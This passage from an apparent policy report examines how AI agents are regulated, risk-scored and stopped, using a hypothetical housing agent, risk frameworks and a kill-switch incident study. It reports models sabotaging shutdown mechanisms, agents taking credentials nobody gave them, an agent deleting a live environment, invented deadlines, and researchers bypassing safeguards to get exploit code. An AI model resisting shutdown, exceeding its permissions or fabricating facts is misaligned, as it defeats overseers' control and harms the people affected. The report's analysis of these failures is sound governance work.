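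The second problem is whose interests an agent serves. In June Senator Warner's office (2026) published a summary of the draft AI AGENT Act, which would require consumer agents with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards to protect their users in a "fiduciary-like" manner. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the interests of the person they act for first. The draft is also meant to let start-ups compete with the largest technology companies. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a similar duty of loyalty, especially in finance and healthcare, and notes that companies do not currently have to disclose conflicts of interest in their agents.

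Such a duty would matter for a shopping agent that earned commission from one shop. It would not have protected the people at Flat 14, because their landlord was the user and the agent acted in the landlord's interest. The outgoing tenant and the woman who received the letter needed protection from somebody else's agent, which consumer, housing and data protection laws are already meant to provide.

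### Expertise, speed and old definitions

Expertise is a good reason to rely on existing regulators. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains a household's spending and later helps the household apply for loans. The FCA already knows when helping someone to borrow becomes credit broking, which requires authorisation. A new AI authority would have to learn this, along with what counts as an unfair eviction or a misleading price.

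But this expertise has gaps. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, points out that the forum's members understandably concentrate on consumers, while nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent might, for example, get a date wrong when applying for a disability benefit. Shopping rules would be a poor substitute for a policy here, because the claimant cannot apply to a different benefits office instead. The best reply is that the government could fill this gap without a horizontal law, by telling its own departments what to accept from agents.

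British regulators also acted quickly when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse. On 24 November, in the week of the launch, the CMA confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangements with the ICO. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, by contrast, do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether they would cover a product like Muse.

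This speed depends partly on the company's cooperation. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out its expectations for firms that launch personal agents. Legal 500 reports that the DRCF expects firms to contact the regulators early, meet the requirements before launch and reassess the product whenever they change it. According to Loosemore, the DRCF complains in the letter that engagement has not been "consistently early or open". Companies have a reason to cooperate when the CMA can fine them 10% of their turnover, but a small foreign developer with no British office has much less to fear.

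The third argument is that existing law does not need a definition of an AI agent, because a false deadline is false whether a clerk or an agent wrote it. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA does not favour sweeping new rules, which the CMA thinks might be heavy-handed. Reed and colleagues describe a case that supports this view. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

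However, agents can fall outside the definitions in existing laws. Ofcom could investigate whether the social network X had protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but it had no power over how X's separate Grok service created them. The Online Safety Act was written for content that users generate or share on the regulated service. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides how and why to use personal data, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. SCL's *When AI Acts* notes that it becomes much harder to determine which company is which when several supply the model, the tools and the data for one agent. Parliament can amend such definitions one at a time, which is slower than issuing guidance but probably faster than writing an AI act.

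### What a deployer can know and control

The most detailed case against leaving the approach as it is comes from Reed and colleagues, legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London whose project Microsoft funded. They studied the regulation of online content, data protection and financial services, as well as the AI Act. They argue that regulators in these fields assume a company can foresee and control the risks of its activities. Holding a company accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control at the same time.

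With an agent, these often belong to different companies, and a supplier may keep its model's weaknesses confidential. The regulator then holds the deployer responsible because that is the company it can reach.

The best reply is that a deployer can limit what a model does without understanding it, just as an employer can limit what employees do without knowing what they think. The housing association could not have predicted the letter, but it chose to let the agent send letters without approval and change door codes without checking that the tenant had gone. Data protection law and British financial regulation also require companies to achieve certain outcomes, so in principle the reason for a failure does not matter.

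Reed and colleagues give two answers to this. First, outcome rules are less strict in practice than they look, because regulators are often more lenient with a company that followed their guidance. The real standard becomes something like due diligence, which again depends on what the company could have foreseen. Second, agents make mistakes that people do not, for example because they imitate causal reasoning without really doing it, so experience of managing staff is of limited help.

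They suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly compares self-driving vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. At Flat 14, the letter would fail this test, because a competent housing officer does not invent deadlines. The door code is harder to judge, since an officer who read the same database might have cancelled it too.

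They also want regulators to extend their oversight to suppliers. The FCA already does this indirectly by making financial firms obtain certain promises from companies they outsource work to, including access to premises and data. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, which brings it partly under financial regulation. A housing association probably lacks the bargaining power that a bank has to get such promises. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers instead now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot take away a tenant's rights against the landlord, but it may leave the landlord unable to recover the cost from the company best placed to prevent the mistake.

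### Supervision after the event

Regulators mostly investigate failures after they happen, using information from the company they supervise. Reed and colleagues argue that this is too late for agents and that regulators learn too little from it. The company may not be able to say why its agent acted as it did, and the agent's explanation may be plausible but false.

Close monitoring can also count against a company. If a bank finds bias while checking its agent for the FCA, it has written evidence that it knew about a possible breach of data protection law. A bank that never looked can more easily claim ignorance. The four regulators could reduce this problem by agreeing to treat such findings leniently when a company reports and corrects them, as Australia plans to do for incidents.

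Existing law can influence companies before anything goes wrong, despite the complaint that it acts too late. The prospect of a fine affects what a company does in advance, which is how most law works. Existing regulators can also require precautions, as trading rules do when they require brokers to block excessive orders. Reed and colleagues themselves argue that a deployer should use technical means to keep an agent within expected limits, and data protection law requires companies to build safeguards into their systems. A regulator could therefore check whether an agent is able to cancel a door code without approval, and would not need to predict when it would do so.

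Fines deter only companies that expect to be caught, though, and nobody is going to inspect every landlord's software. Reed and colleagues want supervision to happen closer to real time, with access to logs while the agent is running, clear routes for reporting problems and possibly the authority to suspend it. They conclude that AI systems would almost certainly have to do most of this supervising. Such a system might have detected that a door code had been cancelled while the tenant was still using it, but someone would first need the right to collect the lock, letter and payment records in one place. In Britain, each regulator's powers are likely to cover only some of those records.

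## Scoring an agent's risk before deployment

British regulators mostly investigate an agent's failures after they happen, so the organisation that wants to use the agent is usually the first to judge its risk. Several groups have published methods for doing this before deployment. The most mechanical method converts twelve ratings into a low, medium or high risk tier, while others only list what assessors should describe.

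### Why ordinary risk assessment stalls

In conventional risk management, an assessor works from a complete list of what a system will do and reviews each new activity before it starts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, explains why this fails for a general-purpose agent. An agent told to let a flat within a week has no fixed list of activities, and it may handle the same instruction differently the next time. Assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. The usual remedy is to narrow the agent until its actions fit a traditional assessment. It can then follow a set procedure, such as extracting figures from claim forms, but it loses the flexibility that made it attractive.

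Reid and colleagues do not report how many agents were refused. But the organisations they consulted mostly use agents for internal work that someone can check or for narrow tasks with customers, as one would expect if assessors insisted on a complete list.

The list also grows quickly as an agent gains access to more systems, because what it reads in one, such as a waiting list or an email account, can affect what it does in any other, such as a bank or door locks. Among *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 systems have 45 pairs and 20 have 190. An assessor could work through 45 pairs, but the order of the steps also matters, and an agent that takes five steps, each in any of 10 systems, has 100,000 possible sequences.

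Assessing an agent's permissions instead of its activities avoids much of this. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) recommends that regulators audit an agent's written instructions, its tool permissions and the code around its model. It describes an agent's intermediate steps as inherently unforeseeable but says its tools strictly limit what it can do. Both can be true, since an agent with 100,000 possible sequences of steps may have only ten tools. But the limit is looser than the paper suggests, because OpenAI's agents got around their limits, and permission to send letters doesn't restrict what an agent writes in them.

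Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives. An organisation could approve the agent's plans one at a time instead of approving the agent. A housing officer who saw "cancel door code, Friday noon" in a plan might have telephoned the caretaker, but an agent can depart from its plan as it works. Or the organisation could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as it builds a good record. However, Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it answerable. A new version of the model could also make the old record worthless.

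### Deciding what counts as an agent

An organisation also has to know which of its systems need this kind of assessment. Osmond and Jego compared eleven definitions of agentic AI and found four recurring mistakes: describing software as if it thought like a person, requiring several agents, treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and claiming that agents learn and remember. Their selection is uneven. It includes a press release from the Bank of Singapore, and it takes the Singapore government's definition from a 2020 framework for AI in general instead of the newer one for agents.

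The second criticism matters most for risk assessment. The EU's data protection supervisor and a European Commission report on the agent industry both reserve "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents work together. This definition would exclude the housing association's agent, a single model with powerful tools, but might include a group of models that only sent each other messages, even if they could do very little harm.

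Osmond and Jego's criticism of autonomy levels is less convincing. They are right that a chatbot becomes an agent when a developer changes its structure by putting the model in a loop with tools, but two agents with the same loop still differ if only one needs approval before it pays anyone. Osmond and Jego are also right that the word "learning" can mislead, because the underlying model does not change while the agent runs. But saved notes do change what an agent does later. The housing agent's notes about faster replies led to the made-up deadline, so an assessor has good reason to ask about memory.

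### Twelve ratings and three tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a method that gives a definite result. The assessor first picks one of seven types of agent, such as coding assistant, transaction agent or physical agent. The assessor then picks one of five levels of autonomy, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. Next, the assessor rates the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions.

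For each dimension, the table shows what earns a 3, the rating Liu and colleagues give a typical physical agent such as a driverless car, and a plausible rating for the housing agent.

| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Physical agent | Housing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 | 2 |
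| Action authority | Full power to carry out transactions | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 1 | 3 |
| Blast radius | Harm across the organisation or to the public | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or highly valuable data | 2 | 3 |
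| Aggregation risk | Data combined across sessions, or inferences from it | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes for data to leave | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **23** | **29–32** |
| **Average** | | **1.92** | **2.42–2.67** |

Four of the ratings behind the 1.92 average are 3s, the maximum, although the average suggests medium risk. An agent with eleven 2s and a single 1 would have the same average without any maximum ratings. If the high tier started at an average of 2.5, none of the seven examples from Liu and colleagues would reach it. The highest average among them is 2.33, for autonomous agents.

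Liu and colleagues use what they call a critical dimension approach, in which a single rating of 3, or autonomy at level L5, makes an agent high-risk whatever its other ratings. The physical agent is therefore high-risk. An agent whose highest rating is 2 is medium-risk, and an agent needs a 1 on every dimension to be low-risk.

The paper also uses an average rating of 1.5 as the boundary between the low and medium tiers, but under its rules as written, an agent's highest rating alone determines its tier. An agent with only 1s averages exactly 1, so it is low-risk. Any 2 makes an agent at least medium-risk and any 3 makes it high-risk, whatever the average.

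The rule rates four of the seven examples as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. One of the high-risk examples only advises people. It averages 1.42 and is in the same tier as a surgical robot solely because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that no number of harmless features should offset a dangerous one. That is reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't help an organisation with twenty high-risk agents decide which to examine first. Listing the dimensions rated 3 would help more than either the average or the tier.

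The ratings also depend heavily on the assessor, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For example, they describe transaction agents as making purchases and payments, so by their definition these agents should be rated 3 for action authority. But they give their example transaction agent a 1, the rating for an agent that can only read or advise, and it comes out as medium-risk. Correcting that one rating would move the agent to the high tier.

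### What the score reveals about the housing agent

The housing agent is high-risk. It pays contractors, uses other companies' systems, deals with the public, keeps long-term notes and holds applicants' financial details. Its ratings for autonomy and reversibility are uncertain, but they don't affect the tier. A generous assessor might rate its autonomy 2 because an officer could intervene, while a stricter one would rate it 3 because nobody was watching. Reversibility could also be a 2 or a 3, because the association can undo some of the agent's actions but not all.

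High-risk agents are supposed to have outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval. Monitoring might have caught the lockout if someone had told the monitors to look for cancelled codes on occupied flats. The score gives them no reason to look for these, because none of the ratings covers the effects of database errors.

The tier would also give the association little reason to make the agent safer. Suppose the association removed the agent's control of door locks and payments and its ability to send letters, so that it only ranked applicants for an officer. The agent would still handle regulated data and be high-risk. The change would have prevented everything that went wrong at Flat 14, but it would show up only in the individual ratings.

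The dimensions also miss two things that mattered in the earlier cases. They cover what an agent can reach but not what it depends on. One power cut could stop so many San Francisco robotaxis because they depended on traffic lights and remote staff, yet the physical agent gets a 1 for system reach. No dimension rates influence over people, so an agent that only talks gets a 1 for action authority, however persuasive it is.

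### Harm that spreads through a bank

ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any agent in it. This works when one dangerous agent makes the group dangerous, but less well when the danger comes from how the agents combine. In Mohanty's hypothetical example of the second case, one agent at a bank checks new customers' identities, another approves loans and a third transfers money.

A foreign attacker finds a weakness in the first agent's procedure and uses it to open accounts for people who don't exist. The loan agent relies on the identity check and approves credit. The transfer agent pays out the money, which leaves the country before staff notice, and customers' identity data goes abroad as well. The second and third agents work as the bank intended, but on false information. If each of the three were rated medium-risk on its own, the group would be rated medium-risk too, even though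 the fraud needed all of them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents together, in the arrangement the organisation will use, because agents that pass their own tests can still fail as a system.

Mohanty uses the case to illustrate five levels of harm: individual, organisational, national, societal and geopolitical. Individual harm includes lost privacy, lost money and injury. Organisations can lose trade secrets or have to stop work, and countries can suffer attacks on critical infrastructure. Societal harm includes mass unemployment and loss of trust, and geopolitical harm includes cyberwarfare and disputes between states. Harm can also spread in ways nobody anticipated, so the levels do not form a strict order.

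Mohanty argues that the bank fraud would reach all five levels. The first two are clear, because customers lose control of their data and the bank loses money. The other three need further assumptions. One fraud would probably not damage trust in banks generally, and a dispute between governments would depend on who the attacker was and whether a state had helped.

The five levels help an assessor notice people they might otherwise overlook. At Flat 14, an assessment of harm to the housing association would have covered the wasted deposit but perhaps not the tenant on the pavement. However, the levels provide no way to estimate how likely harm is to spread from one to the next. Mohanty suggests a matrix of an agent's features against the likelihood of cascading harm, but someone would still have to supply the likelihoods.

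### The chance of at least one error

One of the industry leaders Mohanty interviewed suggested multiplying the probability of error by the number of steps as a rule of thumb for long chains of actions. The result is the average number of errors, not the probability of an error. For an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps, reading it as a probability would give 10% after 10 steps, 100% after 100 and an impossible 200% after 200. Over 100 steps, the agent will make one error on average, but some runs will have two or three and others none.

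If each step has probability *p* of an error, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps at 1% each | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 2 | 86.6% |

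The rule of thumb works for short chains but badly overstates the risk for long ones. Still, an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right has a high chance, 63%, of making at least one error in 100 steps. To reduce that chance to 10%, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent misunderstands its goal in one of every 100 runs, gets all 100 steps of that run wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other runs. Its error rate per step is still 1%, but the chance that a given run contains an error is also only 1%. The formula would overestimate how often this agent fails, and it doesn't measure how many steps go wrong when it does.

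In practice, errors cluster. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people kept telling them it didn't exist.

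Checks lower the risk if the checker's errors are independent of the agent's. If a checker caught nine errors in ten, the rate of uncaught errors per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps from 63% to about 10%. But a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

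The formula also gives a typing error the same weight as a wrongly cancelled door code. It would have been little use at Flat 14 anyway. The agent took about nine steps that week, which at a 1% error rate per step gives a 9% chance of at least one error, but it followed the database correctly when it cancelled the tenant's code. The record was wrong, so a perfectly accurate agent would have cancelled the code too.

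### Guidance from Singapore, NIST and the World Economic Forum

None of the three main sets of guidance on agents from public and international bodies produces a numerical risk score. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* has four parts, which cover assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and users' responsibilities. An organisation judges the risk from factors such as the field of use, the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible.

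The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI risk framework in 2023 with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Osmond and Jego consider it inadequate for agents because it relies on testing, which they say measures a fixed output against a known answer. That view of testing is too narrow, since the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, tests agents on whole tasks. According to Mohanty, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since started work on standards for agents, mainly covering shared protocols and agents' security and identity. Those standards would help people trace an agent after an incident but not rate its risk.

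The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) gives the most detailed method of the three. An assessor profiles an agent by its function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. In the worked example, a robot vacuum cleaner is a predictable specialist with medium autonomy and low authority, operating in a moderately complex environment. The organisation then uses the profile to choose tests and safeguards.

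| Method | Domain | Sector | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Physical agents are a separate type; no rating for influence on people | Recorded, but does not affect the tier | "Real-time decision-making" is on a checklist that does not affect the tier |
| Singapore, 2026 | What the agent can reach and change | Part of judging how serious an error would be | Approval points and monitoring |
| NIST, 2023 | Real and virtual environments | One framework for every sector | Left to the organisation |
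| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Software and robots | Part of the use case | Not one of the seven dimensions |

Speed gets the least attention, although it determines whether a person could step in before the damage is complete. An assessor could account for it by comparing the time an agent needs to do serious harm with the time a responsible person needs to notice and stop it.

The Forum's method would have come closest to identifying the problem at Flat 14. It defines a complex environment partly by incomplete information, changing conditions and others whose behaviour affects the result. An assessor who described the housing agent's environment in those terms would have had to consider that tenants change their plans and that not every change reaches the database. ARC has no rating for this. The drawback of a profile is that two organisations can produce identical profiles of an agent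 and then choose very different safeguards.

The World Economic Forum treats autonomy and authority as settings that an organisation can change, an idea that its *From chatbots to personal assistants* develops further. The association could let the agent rank applicants and pay small deposits on its own but require approval for door codes. In a playbook of May 2026, the Forum adds an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which its *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* describes as a way to make an agent's actions auditable and enforceable. The profile could be more useful than a tier, as long as somebody updates it whenever the permissions change.

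### The Kiro outage and whether scores predict harm

The December 2025 outage involving Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, is a real incident on which to try one of these methods, though the parties disagree about what happened. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro change a system, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment.

Amazon blamed user error instead of AI. It said someone had misconfigured the access permissions, and the same thing could have happened with any other programming tool or with a person typing the commands. It also said the interruption affected one service in one region, a tool customers use to view their costs. Afterwards it required a second person's review for access to live systems.

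The two accounts are compatible, because Kiro may have made a bad choice that it should never have had the permissions to carry out. Amazon is right that an employee with the same access could have done the same damage, but its argument about permissions does not settle whether an employee would have chosen to delete the environment.

For coding assistants, Liu and colleagues add four deployment models to ARC. A tool that can edit files but needs approval falls under the second and should be rated medium-risk, while a tool with access to live systems falls under the fourth and should be rated high-risk. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless someone changes that setting. An assessor who relied on the default could have chosen the second model, even though the tool's real permissions put it in the fourth. An assessor using ARC would therefore have rated the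 risk correctly only if they knew the real permissions, and misconfigured permissions often go unnoticed.

This is a weak test because it covers only one incident, which happened seven months before Liu and colleagues published ARC. They describe their scores as illustrative and do not compare them with later incidents. Mohanty's banking case is hypothetical, and the Forum's vacuum cleaner example only illustrates how to fill in a profile. None of these examples is evidence that a higher score means more harm.

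An inexpensive first test would be to have several assessors score the same agent and see whether they agree. A score that depends mainly on the assessor cannot predict much. To test whether scores predict incidents, researchers would need to score a large number of agents before deployment, follow them for a year or more, and compare the number and seriousness of incidents in each tier. If 200 high-risk agents had ten incidents and 200 medium-risk agents had four, the difference could still be due to chance. Organisations would presumably also put stronger safeguards on agents scored as high-risk, which could prevent incidents and make a good scoring method appear to fail.

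Researchers would also need to know about incidents. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record failures that were already publicly known, while organisations keep quiet about those they discover internally, partly to protect their reputations. Amazon, for example, knows far more than any outside assessor about how often its Kiro agent has nearly deleted something. Mohanty wants voluntary reporting without penalties to fill this gap.

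## Who can stop an agent that is running

An organisation can score its agent correctly and still have to halt it, and nobody can tell from the score who may do that or how. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the term "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests that engineers only have to build the right device. People also need permission to use it and grounds for doing so.

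He asks four questions about any stop: what people can halt and with what side effects, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. He then compares the answers for three familiar kinds of machine with those for an AI agent.

| Model | What people can halt | Who may halt it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | One machine, at once and fairly safely | Anyone present | A visible danger | Anyone's |
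| Process plant | A running process, in a set order | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Readings past a set threshold | Experts' and regulators' |
| Railway | One train among many | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers decide | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Several parts, each separately | Developer, deployer and infrastructure company, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Divided, with no means of combining it |

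Even on an escalator, a marked stop button may go unused in an emergency. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

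A running chemical plant has to keep heat, pressure and reacting material under control, so cutting the power can cause the release that the operator wants to prevent. Trained staff therefore follow a written sequence to shut it down, helped by automatic systems that act when sensor readings reach set thresholds. But staff can misread the signs. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, they attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

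A stopped train endangers the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile along the line and lay small explosive charges to warn the next driver. On a modern train between stations, pulling the passenger alarm only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get out safely.

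### Why one halt may not be enough

An agent can combine all these difficulties. Perez lists six points at which someone could halt it: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the wrapper (the program that carries out the agent's actions), the servers running the model, the chips in those servers, and the electricity supply. Different companies usually control these points.

If the developer cuts off access to the model, the wrapper can still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer blocks one tool, the agent may find another way to do the task. If a cloud company shuts down the wrapper's server, someone can start the wrapper on another one. None of these steps reverses a payment the agent has already made or recalls a letter it has already sent.

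An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and the rate of resistance was about 16% in a different test that used realistic, harmless tasks.

Perez points out that the model can't by itself prevent anyone from revoking a password or closing an account, because ordinary software enforces both. This helps as long as the owner knows which passwords the agent has. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had taken credentials that nobody had given them, and nobody can revoke stolen credentials until someone notices the theft.

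Some agents can be stopped by people who have no authority over them. One shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

In the physical domain, stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. In July 2013 a freight train loaded with crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. San Francisco's robotaxis did far less harm, but they had also stopped in places where standing still was dangerous.

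### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez took the AI Incident Database as it stood in May 2026 and set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions. He had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classify the remaining 1,400, then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the other 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Perez did not count actions taken after the harm was over, such as a shopping centre withdrawing its security robots within days of one running into a small child.

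In the other 241 cases, private organisations such as developers withdrew the system 76 times, public authorities ordered a halt 58 times, courts ordered one 41 times, and platforms or cloud companies cut the system off 34 times. Technical stops inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32 cases.

In 340 of the 972 cases where no one stopped the agent, someone had a way to stop it but did not use it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing, and Perez recorded which.

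| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Simple tools | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A platform can usually take down a deepfake, but the law may not require it to. No legal power could have made a Tesla brake in 2016 when its cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

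However, part of the contrast comes from Perez's rules. He counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, even though platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. He accepts that the finding depends heavily on this choice. He also has no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. The models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. When he re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five.

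His example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, shows how fine these distinctions are. He classifies it as a case of missing authority, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to the program and allowed its use within limits. That looks more like a court declining to use a power it had.

The figures for agents need even more caution. Of the 30 cases in which technical means were missing, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots and only 6 involve software agents, so these cases are weak evidence about an agent like the housing association's. Systems resisted a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents. Agents were somewhat more likely than simple tools to be stopped (32% against 18%), but Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are more wary of agents or because agents are more dangerous.

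The database consists of reported harms, so it probably misses most cases where someone stopped a system in time. The 80% figure fairly describes the database, but it isn't the failure rate for attempts to stop a system in general.

### What existing law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven. This proportion is a little misleading because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a company to end a conversation. Counting them as one would make it seven in 28. He also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, where stop powers are often strongest.

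Only three of the seven, those from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly suspend a service or a customer's right to use it. The leading developers promise in their safety policies to delay or withhold new models, but according to Perez, these policies do not provide for halting a model already in use.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state or specify what evidence should lead someone to press the button. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use of the system, but deployers rely largely on the provider's instructions to recognise the risk.

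No public authority can press an agent's stop button. National authorities can order a recall, which under the Act includes disabling a system's use, but they may first give the operator up to fifteen working days to act. That period is reasonable for a biased recruitment program but too long to stop an agent that is emptying a bank account.

Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that no law had required to build one. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, covers the shutdown only in a provision that funds research into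 how to make it work.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can also order a suspension. But none of the forty instruments sets out how several companies should coordinate a stop, or who may authorise a restart.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

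The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 without using any AI law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the national security concern. The order required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

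Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. This is the company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't compare its evidence with the government's because the government has not published the directive.

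Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's own figures. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

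The stop was technically easy because one company controlled access to both models. Its legal basis was much less clear. The directive was an export-control measure, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of such controls. Executive Order 14409, issued earlier that month, did not create a power to order such a stop either. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

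The order was also imprecise. It singled out foreigners, although the worry was a way around the safeguards that Americans could use just as easily. Because Anthropic could not separate the two groups, American security teams lost the models as well. Any customer's agent in the middle of a task on Fable 5 would also have lost its model, but the orders and messages it had already sent would not have been undone.

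The restart went better than the stop. The company changed its safeguards, government researchers tested them, and access came back gradually. But no public rule set conditions for restoring access, so the company and the government had to work out the process as they went along.

The US aviation regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, which Perez also describes, is a useful comparison for the June directive. The regulator published an emergency order under a specific statute and let aircraft already in the air land. It lifted the order in 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed. It had issued the order before anyone had established the cause of the two crashes. Acting on early evidence therefore does not by itself make the June directive wrong, although the aviation regulator had two crashes to point to and Anthropic says nobody had shown it any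 harm.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

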